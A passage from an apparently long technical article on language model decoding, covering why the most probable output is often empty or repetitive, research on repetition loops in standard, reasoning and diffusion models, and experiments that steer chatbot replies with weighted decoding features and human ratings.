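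The evidence that evenness itself matters is weaker. Meister and colleagues also tried penalising the variance of surprisal alone, which is closer to the hypothesis, but this did worse than penalties that also discourage high surprisal. The benefit may come from avoiding very surprising words. Neither kind of penalty would discourage a repetition loop, because every word in the loop has similarly low surprisal.

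### Tasks with one right answer

If the mode fails because the probability is spread over many good answers, it should work on tasks that have few. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compares translation with grammatical error correction, using the same architecture for both. It measures uncertainty as the average number of edits needed to turn one human reference into another, divided by the references' average length. By this measure, translation is much more uncertain than error correction.

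Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, while grammar correction quality levelled off at a width of about 10. Beyond that width, the search always found the most probable correction, which held about 40% of the total probability on average. In translation, a width of 500 still missed the most probable translation for over 20% of sentences in every language pair. Within each task, sentences whose references disagreed more also tended to cause more search errors, though the correlations were weak (around 0.2).

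Guidance is mostly used for chat, stories and poems, where a prompt has far more acceptable answers than a sentence has translations. The comparison between grammar correction and translation suggests that searching for the most probable output would give the worst results on these open-ended tasks. But grammar correction and translation differ in more than the number of acceptable answers, and neither provides much evidence about repetition, which is the more familiar fault in open-ended text.

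### From short output to repetition

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, varied only the uncertainty of the task. They took German–English and Chinese–English data from TED talks and cut the source sentences to a set percentage of their length, from 100% down to zero in steps of ten percentage points. They kept the English target sentences whole and trained separate models at each step. The task ranges from translation at 100% to zero, where the model has no source text and can write anything.

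One test sentence is about how long a child born in New Delhi can expect to live. With the full source, a beam of 4 gave a correct translation. With 30% of the source, the output began sensibly and then repeated "a new world" until it ended. With 10%, the output was "a child" eight times. Across the test set, repetition rose smoothly as the source got shorter.

Riley and Chiang expected length bias to lessen as the task became more open, because few people had reported it for stories, but it got worse. With very little source text, greedy decoding produced outputs that were far too long, and wide beams produced ones that were far too short. Wider beams also led to less repetition, probably because the outputs were so short. Random samples showed little length bias or repetition, however open the task was. This supports Eikema and Aziz's point that a model's mode can be bad even when most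 of its distribution is fine.

They use an imagined model that ignores context to explain how the same model can produce text that is too short or too repetitive. Suppose it always gives "the" a probability of 0.05, the end token 0.04, and every other token less. The most probable complete text is the empty one, at 0.04, because a single "the" followed by the end token has a probability of only 0.002. But a greedy decoder takes the most probable token at each step, so it writes "the" forever. The greedy decoder in the coffee example kept adding "drinks" for the same reason.

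Riley and Chiang tentatively suggest that their models paid too little attention to context when they had little source text. If so, putting a large weight on word features that ignore context can artificially produce the same condition. Uncertainty alone doesn't seem to explain short or repetitive output. Training with label smoothing, which spreads probability over more tokens, made the distributions much flatter, but beam search output became no shorter or more repetitive. Riley and Chiang leave open what else about open-ended tasks causes the problem.

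### Good modes under a condition

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model could have a bad mode, meaning that its most probable output is bad. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the good translations are more probable as long as ε is below a third. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts and there are again 10 bad outputs, the good abstracts are more probable only if ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With one bad training example in a trillion, a perfectly trained model would therefore have a bad mode, though sampling from it would produce a bad abstract only about once in a trillion tries.

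Search picks the bad outputs because there are so few of them that each gets a large share of the probability. It avoids varied noise, which is spread over many different texts. If every word in a set of 100-word stories has a one in ten chance of being misspelt, the average sample has ten errors, but the most probable story has none. Sampling and searching for the mode are therefore vulnerable to different faults in the data. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, by Ott, Auli and colleagues, had earlier linked the trouble with wide beams to noisy data and to the number of valid translations. When about 10% of the training examples in Müller and Sennrich's experiment were copies of the source sentence, beam search returned copies around half the time, compared with under 10% for minimum Bayes risk decoding.

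Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to larger models, including LLaMA-7B (a general-purpose model from 2023) and two versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Empty modes |
|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (fine-tuned LLaMA-7B) | 16% |
| Guanaco (fine-tuned LLaMA-7B) | 7.7% |

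The LLaMA models also had faulty modes that weren't empty. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and Guanaco's were often fragments of it. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact, as the uncertainty account predicts. Empty modes were much rarer after fine-tuning on data that always contained full replies. This is a good reason not to apply the older figures to current chat models, which are larger and have had much more of this training.

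If a few bad outputs are sitting on top of many good ones, ruling them out should uncover something readable. Yoshida and colleagues tried this by searching for the most probable text of a fixed length. For a Chinese sentence about a bombing at a Thai tourist site, the translation model gave these results:

| Length in tokens | Log-probability | Most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| any | −7.91 | (empty) |
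| 4 | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The empty translation is about five times as probable as the twelve-token one, which is clearly the best of the four. In general, when the translation and story models had enough tokens for a full sentence, the mode was nearly always fluent, and no new kind of failure appeared. Exact search was too slow beyond 12 tokens, so the finding covers only short sentences, which are too short for a repetition loop to develop.

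For longer text they used beam search and added the log-probability, according to a classifier, that the finished text would have the wanted property. This is guidance with a weight of one. The classifier judges the whole text so far and its log-probability can't exceed zero, so adding words brings no bonus. They trained one such classifier to recognise good replies and used it to guide the original LLaMA-7B on 248 instructions. Human raters preferred the guided replies 55.0% of the time and plain beam search 30.5%, and the rest were ties. Some of that gain came from removing empty replies, but guidance also helped on prompts where beam search had written something, at least according to the reward model whose scores supplied the classifier's training labels. Because those labels reflect general quality as well as whether a reply is broken, the result is better evidence for mild guidance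 than for the quality of the underlying mode.

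## Why a loop keeps going once it starts

A repetition loop takes more than twelve tokens to develop, so it can appear in longer texts, such as the continuation of a news story or blog post. Holtzman and colleagues gave the large version of GPT-2 the openings of web pages, generated 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoders, and counted the texts that ended in a loop.

| Decoder | Texts ending in a loop |
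|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling (k = 40), temperature 0.7 | 8.86% |
| Top-k sampling (k = 40), temperature 1 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 0.36% |
| Human text | 0.28% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% |

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" introduced nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Beam search loops less than greedy decoding, largely because wider beams produce shorter texts. With a beam width of 64 or more, GPT-2 stopped immediately on one prompt and produced no text, a failure also seen in machine translation.

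Sampling is the simplest remedy, but unrestricted sampling also selects many improbable words. In a story about stranded whales, it produced a made-up migrating creature called the "umidauda". Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and unrestricted sampling 0.67 on a measure that combines human judgements with model probabilities.

The two top-k rows differ only in temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 is equivalent to adding each token's log-probability as an auxiliary score with weight 0.43. That small weight made loops eleven times as common. Guidance can therefore cause loops, at least when the auxiliary score is the base model's own log-probability.

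### Each repeat makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues also found that GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase is repeated. This held for most phrases they tried, long or short, and even for random ones. The example below uses invented numbers to show why this matters.

| Repeat | Chance of this repeat | Chance of escape | Still looping | Still looping if the chance stays at 0.50 |
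|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 35% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 30% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 28% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 27% | 3% |

If the chance of repeating the phrase then stays at 0.97, a sampled text takes about 33 more turns, on average, to leave the loop. Greedy decoding can't leave once the whole phrase has a probability above one half, because each token must then be the most probable choice.

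A bonus for topical words might only have to cause the first repeat or two, and the base model's own probabilities could then sustain the loop. This is an inference, because Holtzman and colleagues measured unguided text.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of the context and the decoder by writing the repeated text themselves instead of having the model generate it. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles. They then repeated 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens 100 times each, and recorded the probability the model assigned to every token at each repeat.

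After one earlier copy of a sentence, more than 90% of tokens were more probable than at their first occurrence. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. The probability of real sentences levelled off at a high value within a few repeats, while that of random strings rose more slowly. Greedy decoding and beam search choose sentences that are already probable, so they tend to produce the sentences that loop most easily.

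The suggested cause is copying. After "I love oranges. I love", a model can predict the next word by looking up what followed "I love" last time. Copying is useful for names and set phrases, but people almost never repeat a whole sentence immediately (about 0.02% of the time in the Wikipedia data). Xu and colleagues leave open why models copy so readily.

### Penalties on repetition

Unlikelihood training fine-tunes a model to give lower probability to tokens already in the text. Xu and colleagues compared it with their method, DITTO. DITTO fine-tunes the model on artificially repeated sentences and teaches it to make each copy half as probable as the one before. The results below are for greedy decoding, and values in the last column range from 0 to 1.

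| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, single tokens | 28.3% | 7.4% | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, tokens and sequences | 7.6% | 0.05% | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | |

The stronger form of unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but its text often had little to do with the prompt, which made it less like human writing than the milder form's text. Raters preferred DITTO's text to the stronger form's in 65% of comparisons. Unlikelihood training also left the self-reinforcement effect in place, whereas the probability of a repeated sentence fell quickly under DITTO.

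Sampling made more difference than any of these methods. When the ordinary model sampled from its 50 most probable tokens, the share of four-word sequences it repeated fell to 1.6% and its similarity to human text rose to 0.94. With the same sampling, the model with the stronger unlikelihood training repeated 0.09% of its four-word sequences, far less than people do.

During decoding, a repetition penalty lowers the score of every token already in the text. It is an auxiliary score with a negative weight, so it can also be too strong. Suppose the next word in a loop has a probability of 0.97 and the best unused word has 0.01. The penalty has to exceed 4.6 on the log scale to break the loop. In an ordinary sentence, "the" might have a probability of 0.4 and the best unused word 0.01, a gap of only 3.7. A penalty that breaks the loop would also rule out "the", and the decoder would soon run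 out of common words. The gap is smaller early in a loop, so a milder penalty can work then.

N-gram blocking doesn't depend on these gaps. Blocking repeated three-word sequences stops any exact loop of three words or more, but it also forbids a second mention of "New South Wales" and can't stop a text from making the same point in different words. Xu and colleagues object that blocking and unlikelihood training also penalise necessary repetition, though they used three-word blocking themselves for summaries, which are short.

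### Where the first repeat comes from

Self-reinforcement explains why loops last, but something has to start them. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, simplify the model so that each word depends only on the one before. Under greedy decoding, every word then has exactly one successor. As soon as a word comes up for the second time, the text has to follow the same path as before, and it goes round forever. For other decoders, they define an average repetition probability:

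R = Σₖ tr( B²ᵏ / (ζn)ᵏ )

B is the table of probabilities that one word follows another, excluding the end token, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace (tr) adds up the chances of returning to the starting word after 2k steps, or two passes through a loop of k words. Under greedy decoding, ζn is 1 and the sum can be infinite.

Fu and colleagues prove that the upper bound on R is lower when the probabilities are more evenly spread, which would explain why sampling helps. Cutting off improbable tokens concentrates the probability on the rest, so it should make repetition slightly worse at a fixed temperature. Consistent with this, Holtzman and colleagues found loops in 0.22% of GPT-2's texts when sampling was unrestricted and in 0.78% when it was limited to the 40 most probable tokens.

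In this theory, repetition also comes from "high-inflow" words, which are probable after many different words and therefore easy to return to. Weighted decoding can create such words, since a bonus for "sea" raises its odds by the same factor whatever the previous word was. This link is plausible, but Fu and colleagues did not study guidance.

Xu and colleagues object that real models use much more context than the previous word. In the simplified model, which uses only the previous word, a word is as probable after its tenth repeat as after its first, so self-reinforcement can't occur. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models that use the whole context, but they treat the effect of context as random variation that averages out to zero. The extension doesn't seem to cover self-reinforcement, which consistently raises the probability of another repeat.

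The role of inflow is also doubtful. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 models from 96 random token pairs and repeatedly chose the most probable next token given only the last two. In the 13 models that allowed a comparison, the most common endpoint usually had high inflow, but frequent words generally do. The endpoint's inflow stood out from that of 50 similarly frequent words in only one model.

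The same experiment compared two model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, trained on the same data. Both often reached a line break, but only the Pythia models then kept producing line breaks. Training data alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model gets stuck, at least with a two-token window. With a 16-token window, the effect disappeared in four of six models. Training data still matters, though. Vera Zúñiga describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was and found that more repetitive text led to more repetitive output.

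### Switching neurons off and on

If copying drives loops, some parts of the network should be more active during a loop. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for such neurons in four models with roughly two to three billion parameters. They collected 1,000 looping texts per model and compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the loop with its average over the loop's first 30 tokens. A small number of neurons, mostly in the last layer and the middle layers, became much more active, and their activity grew as the loop went on.

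Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons to zero from the start of the loop in 100 new texts per model. The number of looping texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and the remaining text stayed grammatical. Switching off random neurons had less effect, so these neurons do contribute to loops, but most of the texts still looped without them.

The reverse experiment added 1.0 to the neurons' activity partway through texts that didn't loop. More of the texts began to loop as the number of boosted neurons increased. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then started copying sentences it had written before the change.

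Boosting random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer. Disturbing a model's internal state can apparently cause repetition even when the disturbance is unrelated to copying. This may explain some of the loops from guidance methods that shift internal states, such as the one Tsai and colleagues used for restaurant recommendations, but Hiraoka and Inui did not test such methods.

### Loops in reasoning models

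Loops have become a serious problem for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine such models problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

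Every model looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. A temperature of 0.2 corresponds to a weight of 4 on the model's own log-probability, so here too, more guidance of that kind produced more loops. Smaller models looped more. Among the versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on output from its own reasoning model, the smallest looped in 76% of responses at low temperature and the largest in 37%.

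OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from a larger model, QwQ-32B, meaning it was trained on the larger model's output. The student looped in 30% of greedy responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

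In one response, the student correctly counted the ways to pair up a set of letters, then made little progress and eventually repeated the same statement about how to form a two-letter word. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher the text from just before the final loop, and the teacher made progress when continuing it with greedy decoding.

To find out how learning errors become loops, they trained small models to walk through a network. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, and one branch ends at the goal. In the training walks, each step goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The loop arises like this:

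1. The model learns easily how to jump back, but can't work out which branch leads to the goal.
2. At the junction, it spreads the 0.7 over the five branches, which gives each one 0.14.
3. Jumping back keeps its 0.3 and is now the most probable move.
4. A greedy decoder jumps back, walks to the junction again, and faces the same choice.

Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal 5.5% of the time, whereas guessing a branch would have succeeded 20% of the time. When the branches were shorter, the right one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared. A bonus for an easy, repetitive word could presumably also make a model choose that word over the right step, even if the model had learned the right step, but this experiment included no such bonus.

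Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because it gets the model past the junction without teaching it the right branch. In a version whose training walks also explored wrong branches, accuracy rose from near zero under greedy decoding to 72% at a temperature of 1, but a perfect learner would have scored close to 100%. The model's responses were also 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

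The other mechanism needs only small errors. In a second task, the training walks choose a branch at random, follow it to the end, and start again if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the errors persisted between visits to the junction, so the same branch ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits. A greedy decoder therefore kept returning to the same wrong branches and found the goal only 44% of the time.

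Copying earlier choices can't fully explain this, because the second-ranked branch also tended to stay the same, even though greedy decoding never chose it. Sampling with a positive temperature worked well here, with accuracy of about 99% at every such temperature tested. At a temperature of 1, the responses were no longer than a perfect learner's. Training on walks that slightly favoured unvisited branches removed the greedy loops altogether.

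Neither mechanism requires the probability of a repeat to rise, but Pipis and colleagues made it rise in the first task by including one pure loop in every thousand training examples. The model's probability of jumping back then climbed towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas it stayed roughly flat without those examples. A little repetitive text in the training data may therefore be enough to make loops reinforce themselves in language models, although these are far more complicated than the walks in this task.

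### Too much correction in diffusion models

Continuous diffusion language models generate a whole passage at once rather than word by word. They start from random noise, refine it over many steps, and convert the result into words at the end. Many use self-conditioning, in which the model's estimate of the finished text at one step becomes an input to the next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this feedback causes repetition in a model called ELF (*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models*).

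One experiment varied only the strength of the feedback, multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. With no feedback, 0.09% of four-word sequences were repeats, but the text scored only 52 out of 100 for grammar. With full feedback, repeats rose to 7.2% and grammar to 80. Stronger feedback therefore causes more repetition in this model. This result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, where the feedback comes from the words already written.

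To correct the problem, Zhang and colleagues averaged the feedback in the most repetitive quarter of 4,096 outputs and subtracted the average for the least repetitive quarter. They then subtracted this difference, the "repetition direction", from the feedback at every step, with an adjustable strength. In the table below, repeats are percentages and the other columns use scales of 0 to 100.

| Strength | Repeats | Grammar | Similarity to human text | Similarity between outputs |
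|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.22% | 79.8 | 22.2 | 29.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.52% | 80.8 | 19.1 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 3.11% | 81.2 | 11.7 | 31.3 |
| 2 | 1.85% | 82.7 | 4.9 | 35.9 |
| 4 | 1.58% | 83.3 | 1.0 | 44.2 |

At a strength of 0.5, the correction removed over a third of the repeats with few side effects. At 4, the grammar score was highest, but the outputs were much more alike and almost nothing like human text. Subtracting a random direction at a strength of 0.5 increased repeats to 8.6%, so the benefit depended on subtracting the right direction.

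Too much correction can also bring the repetition back. In LangFlow, another diffusion model, repeats fell as the strength rose to 2, then increased again at 4. Zhang and colleagues describe the same rebound in ELF, where grammar and fluency eventually worsened too. However, their detailed results stop at a strength of 4, where repeats were still falling.

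## A dialogue experiment with human ratings

An early reason for adding weighted terms to the decoding score was that the neural chatbots of the mid-2010s often answered "I don't know" or something equally safe, whatever people typed. A message usually has many acceptable replies, and Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* that these models give common function words higher probabilities than content words. The most probable reply is therefore usually bland.

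Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, tried to fix this by subtracting a second term:

score(reply) = log P(reply | message) − λ · log P(reply)

P(reply) is the probability of the reply when the model hasn't seen the message. "I don't know" could follow almost anything, so its P(reply) is high and the second term counts against it. But any fluent sentence has a higher P(reply) than a jumble of words, so the term works against fluency as well. With invented log-probabilities, it looks like this:

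| Reply | With the message | Without it | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −4 | −5 | −4.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Specific | −9 | −16 | −9.0 | −1.0 | 3.8 |
| Garbled | −18 | −30 | −18.0 | −3.0 | 6.0 |

A weight of 0.5 ranks the specific reply first, as intended. Above about 0.64, the garbled reply ranks above the specific one because hardly anyone would write the garbled reply in any conversation.

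Li and colleagues ran into ungrammatical replies of this kind and tried two remedies. One applies the penalty only to the first few words, which steers the reply away from a generic opening and leaves the rest to the base model. The other, reranking, uses ordinary beam search to produce a list of complete replies, then reorders them by how probable a second model finds the message given each reply. The base model has already given every reply on the list a fairly high probability, so there is little gibberish that even a large weight could move to the top.

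Baheti and colleagues changed the search itself by adding bonuses for words close in topic or meaning to the user's message. They expected the base model to keep the replies grammatical while the bonuses determined the content. They set the weights of the bonuses by reading the replies to 12 dialogues. When Han Solo asked who was in charge, their system gave a good reply, "i am captain kirk commander of the ship". Another reply, about a car that "was parked in a car crash", is on topic but makes little sense.

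### The chatbot and its controls

See and colleagues used a similar relatedness bonus, along with several others, and measured the effect of raising the weights. Their chatbot was a two-layer LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of network than those behind current chatbots. They trained it on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then on PersonaChat, a set of conversations in which paid workers get to know each other while playing assigned characters. The chatbot generated replies using beam search with a beam size of 20.

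They controlled four attributes by adding word features to the beam-search score:

- For repetition, a feature equals 1 if a word would repeat something said earlier, and its weight is negative.
- For specificity, the feature is how rare the word is.
- For relatedness, it is how close the word is in meaning to the user's last message.
- For question-asking, it is 1 for a question mark or a word like "what" or "how", and 0 for everything else.

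Each weight stayed fixed throughout a conversation. The unguided bot repeated itself so much across turns that the team used some repetition control in all the other experiments.

### Rare words

The team measured how rare a word is by how few replies contain it. If the data has R replies and c of them contain the word, its raw score is log(R/c). The team then rescaled the scores so that the most common word gets 0 and the rarest gets 1. The replies below answer somebody who is studying law, and the last column gives the average rareness of the words in each reply.

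| Weight | Reply | Rareness |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | Oh | 0.6% |
| 0 | That sounds like a lot of fun! | 17.1% |
| 3 | That sounds like a lot of fun. How long have you been studying? | 18.3% |
| 7 | I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test | 38.5% |
| 10 | Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui bu acara sya gila … | 71.9% |

A weight of −5 penalizes every word except the most common ones. The penalty for "Oh" is about 0.03. The unguided reply, with seven words and an exclamation mark, would have a total penalty of about 6.8, which makes it about 900 times less likely relative to "Oh" than it was before. Because the penalties add up over a reply, the easiest way to keep the total low is to reply with one common word.

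The reply at weight 3 is the best of the five, though its words are hardly any rarer than those in the unguided reply. It adds a question, perhaps because a positive weight gives almost every word a small bonus, which slightly favors longer replies.

At 7, "majored", "philosophy" and "test" all relate to studying, so the base model apparently still influenced which rare words came up, but its influence was too weak to make them form a sentence.

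At a weight of 10, the rarest word in the vocabulary gets an advantage of about 22,000 to 1 over the most common. Names and foreign words are rare in mostly English data, so they score close to the maximum. Many of them probably came from Twitter, which the team included in its word counts, according to the project's code page, ParlAI's *Controllable Dialogue*. The reply also continues past the part shown in the table, probably because each word adds an average bonus of about 7.2, which favors longer replies.

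Pushing hard towards common words caused repetition too. Repeats made up 10.6% of the two-word sequences within replies at a weight of −10, compared with 0.2% at zero. The repetition controls banned repeated content words but let function words recur, and a model pushed strongly towards common words produces little except function words.

### Related words and question words

The relatedness feature compares a list of numbers representing the candidate word's meaning with another representing the meaning of the user's last message. In this example, the user asks whether the bot often goes to get coffee, and the last column gives the similarity between the question and the reply.

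| Weight | Reply | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | I am a musician. | −0.05 |
| 0 | I do, when I am not playing the piano. | −0.02 |
| 5 | I do, usually at starbucks. | 0.40 |
| 8 | Not usually, especially when you drink latte. | 0.59 |
| 11 | Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc. | 0.72 |

A weight of 5 turns an odd answer into a natural one. At 11, the reply ends in a list of drinks, because each drink scores well against a question about coffee. The ban on repeated content words probably explains why the bot lists several drinks instead of repeating one.

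See and colleagues also had to ban two-word sequences taken from the user's message. Without that ban, the bot repeated the user's words, because the feature rewards replies that are close in meaning to the message and an exact copy is the closest possible.

The question feature did worst. With a positive weight, the bot could produce "What???????" or "Who? When? How?". Every question mark gets the full bonus, so seven of them add seven times as much as one, and a string of question words gets a larger bonus than a proper question that includes ordinary words. A negative weight discouraged harmless statements that contain a question word, such as "I'm learning how to knit".

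### What the raters thought

The team then tested 28 settings of the bot on people. For each setting, more than 100 crowdworkers chatted with the bot for six turns and answered eight questions, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4. The questions covered how much they enjoyed the chat (engagingness), how interesting it was, whether the bot made sense, spoke naturally, listened, repeated itself and showed curiosity about them, and whether it seemed human. The team adjusted the scores for differences between raters. These are the results for specificity:

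| Weight | Rareness | Engaging | Interesting | Makes sense | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 11.1% | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.28 | 3.19 |
| −4 | 15.0% | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.52 | 3.37 |
| 0 | 17.7% | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.58 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 21.2% | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.54 | 3.45 |
| 6 | 25.5% | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.41 | 3.34 |
| 8 | 40.4% | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.87 | 2.54 |
| Human partner | 21.2% | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.68 | 3.36 |

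Engagingness was highest at a weight of 4, where the bot's words were about as rare as people's. It was only 0.14 higher than at a weight of zero, and each score has an uncertainty of roughly 0.12. The drop at a weight of 8 was far larger. Fluency and sense were best at zero, with no bonus for rare words, so both were slightly worse at 4.

Raters also disagreed more at a weight of 8, where the spread in unadjusted fluency ratings was more than twice as wide as at 4. This fits the team's observation that replies turn into nonsense at different weights in different examples, so some people probably had a fairly normal conversation with the same bot that gave others gibberish.

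On these ratings, bots with weights of 4 and 6 were about equally interesting, and neither was much more interesting than a bot with a weight of zero. But the preference was much clearer when new raters compared two finished conversations side by side, one with a more specific bot and one with the bot that had only repetition control, and chose the more interesting speaker. The bot with a weight of 6 won 84.1% of the time and the bot with a weight of 4 won 75.5%, from about 300 judgments each. The researchers suspect that people in the original study were rating the getting-to-know-you task more than the bot. Even human partners scored only 2.92 for interest in that study.

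The best weight therefore depends on what people are asked. Raters found the model most enjoyable to talk to at weight 4, but its lead on interest was bigger at weight 6. The team never compared the two weights directly or tested weight 8 in the same way. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) found that the wording of the question also matters. When raters compared a person with a weak bot, 86.7% agreed on which was interesting if the question offered a choice between "interesting" and "boring", but only 69.6% agreed on which was "more boring to talk to".

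Relatedness produced no good setting at all.

| Weight | Similarity | Engaging | Listens | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 2.45 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.83 | 3.13 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 2.49 | 2.63 |

As the weight rose from zero, similarity kept rising while all three ratings fell. Raters gave the bot lower marks even for listening, although its replies stayed closer to what the user had said. This surprised the researchers, who had read 100 examples themselves and thought a weight of 5 made the bot less likely to ignore people.

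The researchers explain this by saying that crowdworkers mind slight nonsense more than the researchers do, and mind a bland change of subject less. They also say that the bot used rarer words at this weight, but their measurements on the validation data show the same average rareness at weights 0 and 5. In a blog post about the project, See writes that the bot echoed the user too much and made false connections, such as one between "mickey d's", slang for McDonald's, and Mickey Mouse.

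### Training the model on the attribute

See and colleagues compared weighted decoding with conditional training, which builds the attribute into the model. For specificity it works like this:

1. Calculate the average rareness of every reply in the training data, and sort the replies into ten buckets of equal size.
2. Fine-tune the model with the bucket number as an extra input at every word, so that it learns what replies in each bucket look like.
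3. Choose a bucket before a conversation starts. The model then writes replies like the ones it saw with that number.

For the law student, the lowest bucket produced "Sounds like you are a great person!" and a high one produced "That sounds like a rewarding career!". Average rareness in these examples rose only from 16.8% to 24.4%, but all the replies made sense. Raters' engagingness scores also varied less than with weighted decoding, ranging from 2.74 to 2.93 across the five buckets tested, compared with 2.39 to 2.96.

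The range is narrow because the highest bucket only trains the model to write replies like the most specific tenth of real ones. People wrote every example in that bucket, so the model learns unusual words together with the sentences they belong in. A weight has no such limit, and a high one can favor words rarer than anyone would use in conversation.

Conditional training can also fail to teach the model the attribute. The model learned only a very weak link between the bucket number and relatedness, apparently because relatedness depends on the message as well as the reply. Conditional training couldn't control repetition either, because the training conversations contained too few repetitive replies. Weighted decoding controlled both attributes, at least as measured. It needs no examples of the attribute and no retraining, but it produces replies more slowly.

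Conditional training worked much better for questions. The team filled eleven buckets so that 0% of the replies in the first contained a question mark, 10% in the second, and so on up to 100%. Depending on the bucket, the trained bot asked questions in 1.4% to 97.7% of its replies, without producing strings of question marks.

### When repetition control blocks questions

Those question rates held only with repetition control switched off. Changing only the weight on repetition is enough to show the conflict between the two. In this table, a repeated pair is a two-word sequence that the bot used in an earlier turn.

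| Weight on repeated pairs | Repeated pairs | Replies with a question | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 80.9% | 2.29 |
| −0.5 | 19.7% | 73.0% | 2.54 |
| −1.25 | 4.6% | 61.2% | 2.82 |
| −3.5 | 0.8% | 48.9% | 2.93 |
| −∞ | 0% | 46.0% | 2.87 |

People liked the bot far better when it repeated itself less, even when its repetition rate fell below the 4.7% measured in human conversations. An infinite weight did no visible harm here, presumably because it only bans words.

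The penalty did make it harder for the bot to ask questions. Many questions contain "do you" or "what is", and once the bot has used one of these pairs, the penalty applies whenever it uses that pair again. At a weight of −3.5, each repeated pair becomes about 33 times less likely. When the team combined this penalty with the bucket that should have produced a question in 100% of replies, only 79.67% contained one.

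They got around the problem by reranking. They dropped the penalty on repeated pairs during the search, so the bot could form its questions normally, and then used the penalty to choose among the finished candidates. The question rate rose to 99.54%, and repeated pairs rose from 1.3% to 7.6%. The word-by-word penalty had kept the bot from completing questions. Reranking avoided this because they only used the penalty to pick the least repetitive reply from a list that must have consisted mostly of questions.

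Raters found the bot most engaging (2.99) when 65.7% of its replies contained a question, more than twice the human rate of 28.8%. Engagingness fell to 2.74 when 99.5% of replies did, though only 11.9% of raters said the bot asked too many questions at that rate. They rated it the best listener when 48.9% of its replies contained a question.

### One small model and word-level features

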